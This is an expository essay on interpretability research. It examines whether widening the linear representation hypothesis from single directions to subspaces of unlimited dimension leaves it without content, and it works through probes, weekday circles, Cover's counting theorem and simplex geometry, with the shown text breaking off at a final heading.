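# Does allowing subspaces of any dimension empty the linear representation hypothesis?

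## From single directions to subspaces in the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, in its best-known form, holds that an artificial neural network encodes each concept, such as whether a text is in French or whether a film review is favourable, as one direction in the space of its internal states. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, rely on the hypothesis when they read a concept out of a network or change the network's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

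Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which requires a plane. Many researchers have therefore widened "direction" to "subspace", which includes lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and editing internal states, describes features as "directions or subspace" without discussing the difference. But the full space is also a subspace, and it contains everything a network encodes in its internal state, so a hypothesis that allowed subspaces of any dimension might exclude nothing.

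### Activations, directions and subspaces

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A language model produces one activation per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. An activation with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768.

An activation in three dimensions, such as (5, 10, 2), is enough to show the geometry. A direction is a vector of length one, such as u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). We find how far the activation extends along u by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 11. The projection of the activation onto the line through u is 11u = (6.6, 8.8, 0), the point on that line nearest to the activation. If a network encoded favourable reviews along u, the number 11 would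 measure how favourable the review was, and moving the activation at right angles to u would not change that number.

A subspace is a flat set through the origin, and its dimension is the number of independent directions needed to reach all its points. The subspaces of three-dimensional space include lines and planes through the origin, as well as the whole space. Projecting (5, 10, 2) onto the plane of the first two coordinates gives (5, 10, 0), while projecting it onto the whole space leaves it unchanged.

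If the seven weekdays are placed at equal steps around a unit circle in that plane, with Monday at (1, 0, 0), projection onto the first axis merges six of them into pairs: Tuesday and Sunday at about 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Tilting the line ten degrees toward Tuesday within the plane separates all seven, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. So a single line can keep the days distinct while scrambling their order, whereas the plane also preserves the cycle. Whether one dimension is enough depends on what an investigator wants to recover and what kind of function they may use to recover it.

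Researchers look for such structure in a real network in two main ways. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset, which yields either a number or one score per class. They can also intervene by altering an activation during a run, often by adding a fixed "steering vector", and watching how the output changes. Lee and colleagues object that the literature conflates the two. A successful probe shows that information is available in an activation, but an intervention is needed to test whether later layers use it.

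### The 2022 definition and its two strengths

Most recent work starts from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which calls a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. A feature here is a unit that the network itself is assumed to use, whereas a concept is any property of the input that an investigator chooses to name. Each feature fᵢ has its own direction Wᵢ, and if the features have values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. A text that is strongly French and mildly formal might have the activation 3W(French) + 1W(formal).

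The definition requires only the step from feature values to activation to be linear. The features themselves are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input", in the paper's words. A network can also represent more features than the number of dimensions, d, through superposition, which means giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Each active feature then looks like a faint presence of others, but the network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at once.

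Elhage and colleagues expected neural networks to represent features as directions for two reasons. First, older word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, had shown regularities such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Second, linear functions make up most of the computation in a neural network, so the next layer can readily use information stored along directions.

They also cautioned that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. For example, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes that had to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that had to tell "my disc" from "your disc" reached 99%. A linear probe may therefore fail because the investigator has chosen the wrong concept to probe for.

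The 2022 wording also left open how much of a network it was meant to describe. Smith (2024) separated two readings. As Lee and colleagues describe them, the strong version says that linear directions represent all the features neural networks use, while the weak version says that they represent some of them. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but no number of counterexamples can refute the weak one, because its defender can always reply that the feature in question was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues think most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on the weak version, and they doubt that this version deserves to be called a hypothesis.

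The weekday circle bears mainly on the strong version, which requires every feature to be a single direction. A feature that needs a plane refutes that claim. Widening "direction" to "subspace" removes the counterexample, so it matters how much this change weakens the hypothesis.

### "Subspace" as the name of a line

People used the word "subspace" before anyone proposed this repair, and not always with the same meaning. The best-known formal treatment is *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). It began from the question of what the hypothesis meant. In a talk that December, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) said that he had soon turned to this question from asking whether the hypothesis was true.

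Park and colleagues found at least three meanings of "linear representation" in use. Under the "measurement" reading, a linear probe can predict the concept. Under the "intervention" reading, adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Under the "subspace" reading, the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie in a common subspace, which the paper specifies as "(1-dimensional)". The formal definition is narrower. It requires the differences to be positive multiples of one vector, which form half a line, because a change from male to female should count as the opposite of a change from female to male.

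Their theorems connect the three readings. A direction found from pairs of output words works as a linear probe, and a matching direction in the space of contexts works as a steering vector. With a suitable rule for measuring lengths and angles, the two directions coincide. These theorems concern single directions for concepts with two values, and they apply to the last layer of the model, just before it chooses a word. They therefore don't support claims about linear subspaces in general, such as the claim that a middle layer has a two-dimensional weekday feature. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park et al., goes beyond two values and represents categorical concepts as polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons.

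Other work described concepts in terms of linear subspaces without requiring the subspaces to be one-dimensional. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) with a "linear subspace hypothesis", that some linear subspace contains all the information about a concept. Researchers had tested it on grammatical properties such as whether a verb is singular or plural. A line is a natural candidate for such a concept, so how many dimensions the subspace could have was not a pressing question.

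### The weekday circle and the change of title

In May 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that some features did not reduce to single directions. They allowed a feature to be a function from inputs to points in any number of dimensions, and counted it as truly multidimensional only if no rotation or shift would split it into simpler parts. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the resulting shapes.

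Some of the shapes were circles. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle, as were days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic (where counting starts again after the last value, as on a clock) and in the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark word position. The new circles represented concepts that a general language model had learned from text.

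A model may not use a circle that shows up on a plot, so Engels and colleagues also tested models on two tasks where a circle should be useful, adding days to a weekday and adding months to a month. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about what random guessing would give, so its circles do not enable it to do this arithmetic. Engels and colleagues ran their intervention experiments on the two larger models and found evidence that these models use the circles to compute the answers.

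The title suggested that the linear representation hypothesis had failed. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, responded that July in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. He took the blame for some of the confusion, writing that the 2022 definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, by which he meant that they combine through addition and grow stronger through scaling. The 2022 paper had even referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features that was never published.

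A representation can be linear even if some of its features are not one-dimensional. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday part, which is a point on a circle in some plane, and a French part, which is a multiple of one direction. The weekday part is two-dimensional, but the parts still add, and a stronger weekday signal still moves the point outward from the origin, so the representation is linear in Olah's preferred sense.

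Olah thought the additive property was much the deeper of the two, for a practical reason. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods still work with little change, because each point on the weekday circle defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning. A researcher can still probe for Tuesday along a single direction. But if features do not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights.

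Olah acknowledged that this defence has a drawback. A circle contains infinitely many rays, and there is no reason to single out any one of them as the feature. He also found it plausible that any multidimensional feature could be redescribed as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggested that continuity would favour the multidimensional description. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, that would be some evidence for a real circle rather than just seven separate points. He said he was not at all confident that his definitions would last.

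Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. In a revised manuscript, they kept the old title but added a footnote explaining that the features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. The version published in 2025 is titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

The footnote refers to a consensus, but usage is still mixed. Lee and colleagues still list the weekday circle among the non-linear counterexamples to the strong version. Yet their own definition requires only that a matrix and an offset recover the concept's value with small enough error. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle meet that requirement perfectly, because if each day's score is the activation's projection onto that day's direction, the correct day always scores highest. The same circle can therefore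 count as evidence against the hypothesis or as an instance of it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

How much the hypothesis rules out now depends largely on the word "low-dimensional", for which Engels and colleagues give no number. Saying that GPT-2 small represents the weekday in 2 of its 768 dimensions is a strong claim, because the weekday should then make no difference in the other 766. A subspace of 700 dimensions would leave only 68 others, and one of 768 would leave none. Olah's preferred sense of "linear" applies whether or not a feature is one-dimensional, and it sets no upper limit. This leaves open how many dimensions a concept may have before "linear" stops excluding anything.

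## Why a subspace claim with no dimension limit is true of any information

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model stores the weekday in some subspace of its activation space, and means only that one could work out the weekday from the activation's projection onto that subspace. This is a containment claim, and it allows any function for working out the weekday. If it also allows a subspace of any dimension, it is true of any information the activation carries.

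1. The full space is a subspace of itself, and projecting an activation x onto it returns x. In matrix terms the projection is the identity matrix I, and Ix = x.
2. If some function computes a concept's value from x, the same function computes it from Ix. So the containment claim holds of the full space for every concept that anyone could compute from the activation.
3. If the claim holds of a subspace S, it also holds of every larger subspace T that contains S. Anyone who has the projection onto T can project again onto S and then apply the function that worked there.
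4. The claim that some subspace contains the concept is therefore true whenever the activation carries the concept at all. Nothing about where or how the network stores it could make the claim false.

A subspace claim with no dimension limit can still be false if the activation lacks the information. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the first word cannot carry a weekday that the writer picks at random for the tenth word. But without a dimension limit, the claim that a subspace carries the weekday means only that the activation carries it in some form.

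*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* offers a way to measure the loss. It treats a k-dimensional linear feature as one member of the set of all k-dimensional subspaces. By a standard formula, picking out one member takes k(d − k) numbers, where d is the dimension of the full space. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, that is 767 numbers for a line and 1,532 for a plane. For the full space it is zero, because the set has only one member.

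A subspace can have far fewer dimensions than the full space and still contain all the information in a network's activations. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies classifiers that score an input on a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores alone. It shows that a flexible enough classifier can do well even if the "concepts" are random directions. If all the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a matrix can almost certainly rebuild each activation exactly from its scores on m random directions. So if a network's activations filled only 200 of 768 dimensions, a random 200-dimensional subspace would almost certainly contain every concept the network encoded, and a limit of 700 dimensions would exclude none of them.

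### Who has stated the argument

*To lie or not to lie in a subspace* (2014), a mathematical paper on fitting subspaces to data with missing entries, notes that the full space is always a "trivial subspace that fits". It makes no claim about neural networks.

Within interpretability, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, come close. They define a concept subspace as a subspace of activation space, observe that by this definition any subspace qualifies, and ask what makes a good one. They do not conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is empty. They respond with four measurements, each based on training a classifier:

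- Retention is how accurately a classifier predicts the concept from the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately it predicts the concept from what lies outside the subspace.
- Purity is how badly it predicts a second concept from the subspace.
- Interference is how badly it predicts the second concept once the subspace has gone.

The full space gets the best possible score on retention and leakage. Retention is perfect by definition because it is measured relative to accuracy on the full space, and leakage is no better than guessing because nothing lies outside the full space. The full space gets the worst possible score on purity and interference. An investigator who measured only retention and leakage would have no reason to prefer a line to the full space.

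The same trade-off appeared when Naowarat and colleagues enlarged a subspace for speaker identity in HuBERT, a model of recorded speech. They estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and tested it on others. As they raised its dimension from 40 to as many as 700, retention and leakage steadily improved, but purity steadily fell because the subspace also captured information about which speech sound was being made. Interference stayed low up to 500 dimensions, long after purity had begun to fall.

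The four steps count against the "linear subspace hypothesis" in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, since it puts no limit on the subspace's dimension. Guerner and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, but their method avoids the problem by fixing the dimension at K − 1 for a concept with K values and looking for the smallest subspace that captures the concept.

They give an example in which a reasonable-sounding requirement leads to the full space. A two-dimensional activation space has one axis for whether a verb is singular or plural and another for which verb it is. In the texts, 70% of the verbs are "go", always in the singular, and 30% are "walk", always in the plural. Erasing the number axis therefore leaves the number recoverable from the verb axis. A researcher who requires that no information about number remain outside the number subspace has to erase both axes, so the number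 subspace becomes the whole plane. Guerner and colleagues avoid this by measuring information under an artificial distribution in which the two parts of the activation vary independently.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, informally requires that if a flat subspace represents a concept, everything needed to recognise or generate text about the concept should be recoverable from it, "but no more". This last condition excludes the full space, because information unrelated to the concept can also be recovered from it.

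### What a linear readout changes

The argument works only if the readout can be any function. Most probing studies allow only a linear readout, meaning a matrix and an offset. The claim that a linear readout recovers some information from a subspace can be false even when the subspace is the full space.

The standard example is exclusive-or. Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has four activations, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the concept is whether the two coordinates differ. The plane contains this information, since the product of the coordinates is −1 when they differ and 1 when they match. A linear readout would need weights w₁ and w₂ and an offset b such that the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive for the two points that differ and negative for the two that match. The weights cancel when the scores of the two differing points are added, so the sum is 2b, which must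 be positive. The scores of the two matching points also sum to 2b, which must be negative. So no such readout exists, and the best linear readout gets three of the four points right.

If the network computed the product and stored it as a third coordinate, the points would become (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the product could be read from a single direction. A linear probe can test whether a layer contains that third coordinate, and so whether the network has computed the product by that layer.

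Naowarat and colleagues use linear probes, but they note in a footnote that non-linear probes could in principle test whether a concept lies in a low-dimensional subspace when no linear readout separates its values. By that test, the exclusive-or concept would count as lying in a plane. This is reasonable to investigate, but only the requirement that the subspace be low-dimensional would then rule anything out.

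In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng formally distinguish "linear representation", which means that the network adds features into the activation linearly, from "linear accessibility", which means that a linear readout can recover them. When at most k of m possible features are active at once, older results on recovering sparse signals show that a non-linear decoder can succeed with a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). For a million features with a hundred active, k log(m/k) is about 920. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that linear decoding needs more dimensions, and in their abstract they call accessibility "a meaningfully stronger hypothesis".

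A linear readout also limits the subspace's dimension, even if the claim sets no limit. If the matrix W has k rows, Wx depends only on the projection of x onto the subspace those rows span, which has at most k dimensions. A choice among K classes needs at most K − 1, because subtracting the last class's score from every score doesn't change which score is highest and turns the last row into zeros. A readout for a two-way concept therefore uses one direction, and a readout for the weekday uses at most six, or two if the days form a circle. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at least 762 don't affect the weekday readout. If a linear readout recovers the weekday from the full space, then a six-dimensional subspace is enough to recover it.

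Other parts of the activation may still carry the concept. Naowarat and colleagues tested this on gender in BERT, an older language model, using short biographies. The line found by logistic regression predicted gender as well as the full space did, but a classifier could still recover much of the gender information from the rest of the space. A second method, designed for erasing concepts, found a different line that predicted gender equally well and left almost no gender information outside it. The K − 1 bound limits how many dimensions a readout needs, but the claim that the weekday makes no difference in the other dimensions is stronger and needs separate evidence.

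### The two superposition hypotheses

A readout deals with one concept at a time. Engels and colleagues stated their extension of the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about how the whole activation breaks up into features. They began with the 2022 sum of feature directions, which they restated as a one-dimensional superposition hypothesis. The activation for a text t is

x(t) = v₁f₁(t) + v₂f₂(t) + …,

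where the f's are many sparse one-dimensional features and the v's are pairwise δ-orthogonal vectors. "Many" means far more than d, and "sparse" means that each feature is active on few inputs. The vectors are δ-orthogonal if the inner product of any two, scaled to length one, is at most δ in size.

The multidimensional superposition hypothesis replaces each vector with a matrix:

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + ….

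Here the f's are many sparse, irreducible features whose values are low-dimensional vectors, and the V's are matrices whose column spaces are pairwise δ-orthogonal. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

If we remove "many", "sparse", "low-dimensional" and "irreducible" from the second hypothesis, a single feature, f(t) = x(t), with the identity matrix as its V, satisfies what is left, because x = I·x. The δ-orthogonality condition doesn't rule this out, since it compares pairs of features and here there is only one. The weakened hypothesis is therefore true of every network, including one with random weights.

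The one-dimensional hypothesis is just as empty without the conditions "many" and "sparse". Any d-dimensional activation is the sum of the coordinate axes, each multiplied by the matching coordinate, as in (5, 10, 2) = 5(1, 0, 0) + 10(0, 1, 0) + 2(0, 0, 1). The axes therefore serve as d one-dimensional features with exactly orthogonal directions. So limiting features to one dimension doesn't give a claim about sums any content unless there are also conditions on how many features exist and how many are active at once.

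*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes those conditions part of the hypothesis. It writes the activation as Az(x), where the columns of A are feature directions and z(x) lists how active each feature is. It requires that no entry of z(x) be negative, that at most K features be active on any input, and that the directions be spread out enough for the activation to determine which features are active. Without the limit K and the ban on negative values, setting A = I and z(x) = x would satisfy the hypothesis.

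Under these conditions, Peng and colleagues prove that if the inputs cover a rich enough range of feature combinations, any smaller set of directions that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for at least one input. They also derive predictions that could have failed, including that many features found by a small sparse autoencoder should reappear in all larger ones. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 dictionary entries had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. They present this as support for the theory, not as proof that such features exist.

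Engels and colleagues have a reply to the worry that allowing more dimensions weakens the hypothesis. They call the multidimensional version "stricter" than the one-dimensional one, because a multidimensional feature can always be rewritten as a sum of lower-dimensional pieces.

That step is correct. If the weekday sits at angle θ on a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, its contribution is v₁ cos θ + v₂ sin θ, which is a sum of two one-dimensional features. Each is active only when a weekday is present, and both directions stay nearly orthogonal to all the other features. Any activation that fits the multidimensional hypothesis therefore fits the one-dimensional one as well, so the weekday circle is not a counterexample to the one-dimensional hypothesis as stated. It would be one only if the hypothesis also required each one-dimensional feature to be a unit that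 the model uses on its own.

Conversely, any sum that satisfies the first hypothesis also satisfies the second, with matrices one column wide. A one-dimensional feature is low-dimensional, and it is irreducible because it has no parts to split into. As formally written, the two hypotheses therefore allow exactly the same activations.

The multidimensional hypothesis is stricter because of a sentence next to its formal statement, in which Engels and colleagues posit independence between features. The older version left the level of independence unknown. Under this requirement, cos θ and sin θ can no longer be separate features, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values. The weekday therefore has to be a single two-dimensional feature.

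But requiring independence tends to make features larger. Concepts in real text are rarely independent. For example, French texts mention Paris more often than English texts do, and formal texts mention contracts more often than informal ones. If features had to be exactly independent, those that depended on each other would have to merge, then merge again with any others that depended on them, and this might continue until a single feature took up the whole activation. Only the "low-dimensional" condition would then rule out x = I·x, and that condition sets no numerical limit. The reply works for their complete hypothesis, but not for a version that allows subspaces and drops the other conditions.

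Researchers also dispute whether circles need multidimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles, such as the one formed by the months, can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are one-dimensionally linear. Each of the twelve months could then be a feature with its own direction. But if those directions were evenly spaced in one plane, neighbouring months would have an inner product of about 0.87, far too large for any small δ. The features would be one-dimensional but not nearly orthogonal. The paper also finds some features that seem to encode trigonometric values or coordinates along a direction, and treats these as a possible exception to mathematical linearity.

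### Fixing the model, the layer, the feature and the data

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues instead argue that the question of whether the linear representation hypothesis is true is not well defined until someone says what the hypothesis is about. Their proposed definition therefore fixes a model, a location inside it, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The feature comes with a target value for every input, a loss that measures errors, and a tolerance ε.

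The definition separates two claims that they think the literature conflates. The formation claim is that, for some matrix W and offset b, the average loss between Wx + b and the target is at most ε. The use claim is that a specified intervention on such a representation changes the output as a change in the feature should.

This definition rules out many cases. If the four points in the exclusive-or example were equally common, a network that held only their two coordinates would fail the formation test for any tolerance below 25%. A defender could not reply that the claim was about another feature or layer.

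The definition sets no limit on the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions the readout uses. This doesn't matter for a concept with a few classes, because the K − 1 bound keeps the rank low. But the definition also allows targets that are vectors with as many entries as the activation, and the bound doesn't limit the rank for those. If the target is the activation itself, W = I and b = 0 recover it with no error, in every model, at every layer and on any data. Lee and colleagues do not propose such a target, but their definition allows it.

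Less artificial targets can have the same defect. A language model's next word is determined by a matrix multiplication of the last layer's activation, so a linear readout of the model's own preferred next word is perfect by construction. Lee and colleagues mention the activities of features in a sparse autoencoder as targets. In the simple design that Engels and colleagues describe, the autoencoder computes each activity by applying a linear function to the activation and setting negative results to zero. A linear readout can therefore always detect whether such a feature is active, so its success is no evidence about the network.

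A claim about a high-rank readout can still be worth testing if the target is fixed independently of the activation under study, because the readout can then fail. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who tried to use an earlier activation for the first member of a pair, such as a country, to predict the final-layer activation for the second, such as its capital. Both are full activations, so the matrix mapping one to the other could in principle use every dimension. The method worked for relations whose members often appeared together in the training data and failed for rarer ones, such as that between a company and its chief executive.

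The tolerance ε must be chosen with similar care. If a concept is present in 5% of inputs and ε is 10%, a matrix of zeros with an offset that always outputs "absent" passes the formation test, even though it uses no dimensions of the activation. Naowarat and colleagues avoid this by comparing each score with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

The requirement about use does not settle the dimension either. One common intervention rotates the activations from two texts, copies a chosen number of coordinates from the second into the first, and rotates back. As Lee and colleagues note, the researcher chooses that number in advance. If it equals d, the intervention copies the whole activation. Wherever that activation determines the output, the model then gives the second text's weekday, but also its language and tone. To catch this, a test must also require that other concepts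 stay the same. Even then, if an unrestricted non-linear map may replace the rotation, a theorem about such maps limits what the test can show.

If researchers fix the target, loss and tolerance sensibly, the formation claim is a definite statement about the average error over the whole distribution of inputs. But they can only estimate that error from a finite sample, and a readout that can use more dimensions fits the sample more easily, whether or not the claim is true.

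## Why large subspaces fit almost any finite set of data

Suppose a researcher takes 4,000 texts, half in French and half in English, and records one activation for each from Llama 3.1 8B, whose activation space has 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe then separates the two languages without error. If the researcher had instead labelled each text by tossing a coin, a linear probe would almost certainly have separated heads from tails without error too. A linear readout can still fail in principle, as the exclusive-or example shows.

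### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe for a two-way concept divides activation space with a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space, and gives one label to each side. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labelings of N points such a boundary can produce, a result that people usually cite from his 1965 paper. The points must be in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. In d dimensions, the number of labelings is then

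2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four corners of a square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. The two missing ones are exclusive-or and the same labeling with the classes swapped.

The proof adds one point at a time. When a new point joins N others, each labeling of the N points that a hyperplane can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some hyperplane that produces it can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labelings that extend in both ways equals the count for N points in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step gives the formula.

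When N is at most d + 1, the sum equals 2^N, the number of possible labelings. So in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 texts in general position. With 8,194 texts, twice as many, it can fit exactly half of all labelings. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) describe in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* how this threshold sharpens as the dimension grows. By the formula, a probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit more than 99.99% of labelings of 7,800 texts, but fewer than 0.01% of labelings of 8,600.

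Limiting the concept to one dimension does not make the labels harder to fit. The probe for French already uses a single direction, and it can fit any labels because training searches all 4,096 dimensions for that direction. Fitting becomes hard only if the researcher restricts the search before seeing the labels. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label 100 texts. If the line or plane is fixed in advance, a threshold on the line can produce only 200 of them, and a straight boundary in the plane can produce only 9,902.

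*Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps commentary on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's reasoning treats all labelings as equally probable, which real ones are not. French and English texts probably form two clusters, and a hyperplane might separate them even in a sample of a million. The formula therefore can't predict how well a probe will do on a real concept. But it shows that fitting 4,000 texts is no evidence for the concept, since the probe would have fitted any other labels just as well.

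General position is a more doubtful assumption. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They prove that the halfway point then depends on how many dimensions the data span, not the size of the full space. If a model's activations spanned only 200 of its 4,096 dimensions, coin-toss labels would become hard to fit at about 400 texts instead of about 8,200.

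### Seven weekdays in six dimensions

The surplus of dimensions also affects claims about shape. Researchers often summarise a concept by averaging the activations for each of its values, so the weekdays give seven mean vectors. Any two points lie on a line, any three lie on a plane, and any seven lie in a flat set of at most six dimensions. (If the flat set misses the origin, the smallest subspace containing it has one more dimension.) This holds for the weekdays in any model, trained or untrained, and for seven nouns picked at random. If the means are in general position, a linear readout can also tell all seven apart. Finding that a model's mean weekday vectors occupy at most six dimensions therefore gives no information about the model.

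Seven means need not lie in a two-dimensional plane, so the claim that they do could be false. The usual way to look for a plane is principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the points vary along them. If the seven means are all equally far apart, they vary equally in six directions, so any two components hold one third of the variance. If they lie on a circle, two components hold all of it. A plane that held 40% would be weak evidence for a circle, and one that held 95% would be strong evidence that the means are nearly flat.

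A second test is whether the seven labels appear in calendar order. They can go around a circle in 720 orders, or 360 if we ignore direction. Only one of the 360 is calendar order, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching it. A chance match becomes more likely if the researcher inspects many planes. Six components form 15 pairs, which makes 480 planes in a model with 32 layers, so we should expect at least one match by chance.

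How the researcher finds the plane matters even more. If the seven means are equally far apart, each of the 360 orders has a plane onto which they project as a regular heptagon in that order. So a researcher who uses calendar order to search for a weekday circle will find one, and could equally have found a circle with the days in alphabetical order. A claim that points lie in a certain order in a plane has content only if the method for choosing the plane doesn't use that order.

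Principal component analysis meets this condition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and seven days. The first component mostly tracked the time. In the plane of the second and third components, the days formed a ring in calendar order, with neighbours 44 to 60 degrees apart (even spacing would be about 51). Three components form only three planes, so the chance of finding calendar order in one of them at random is under 1%.

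For these sentences, differences between weekdays made up 96% of the variance in that plane. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the difference between weekdays lay outside the plane, which is the quantity to compare with one third. The order of the days also doesn't show whether the circle is an irreducible feature.

### Categories that form simplices

A well-known result about categories has the same difficulty. Park et al. argued that language models represent a category with k members as a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. A simplex with k corners needs at least k − 1 dimensions. They also argued that hierarchy appears as right angles, so that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They derived both claims from assumptions about how a model assigns probabilities to words. They then checked the claims on Gemma, a family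 of open models from Google, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

But k points chosen at random in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always form a simplex too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post by Golechha and co-authors, demonstrated this with five invented categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The code that had found a simplex for kinds of animal also found one for these invented categories. Animal categories still formed simplices when Golechha and co-authors replaced the model's word vectors with random ones.

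They traced the right angles to a step called whitening, which rescales the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction. Suppose whitening places three words at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Call all three "bleggs", and let the blegg vector be their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The step from this average to the first word is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Its inner product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are perpendicular even though "blegg" is a made-up category.

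If a model had fewer words than dimensions, whitening would make all the word vectors nearly perpendicular to each other, whatever the words meant. Gemma-2B has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so this holds only roughly. Still, the cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. The post also found that words for joy were about perpendicular to the sadness direction, though one might expect them to point the opposite way.

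A reader of the post raised another problem with the original plot of animals and mammals. The words for mammals help determine the "animal" direction, so they land on its positive side by construction. The same is true of the invented categories, so the reader asked why anyone would expect their plot to look different. If the reader is right, the plot could not have counted against the theory.

Lee and colleagues recount a reply from Park and co-authors, who point out that subtracting the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector leaves a vector nearly perpendicular to "animal", whereas subtracting a random vector from "mammal" does not leave a vector perpendicular to the random one. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast mostly trivial. "Mammal" is almost perpendicular to a random vector to begin with, so subtracting a random vector of any real length must leave a component pointing opposite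 to it.

A better defence might come from theories of learning. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) connects simplices to earlier work on "neural collapse", in which classification networks move the representations of each category towards the corners of a simplex during training. Similar accounts exist for next-word prediction. If these accounts are right, the number of dimensions is not the only cause of simplices in trained models. But a test would need to measure something that random categories lack, such as tight clustering of a category's members around their corner. Park and co-authors' slides for a 2025 conference use the word "polytopes", which excludes even less than "simplices" because any finite set of points spans a polytope.

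### Held-out data and shuffled labels

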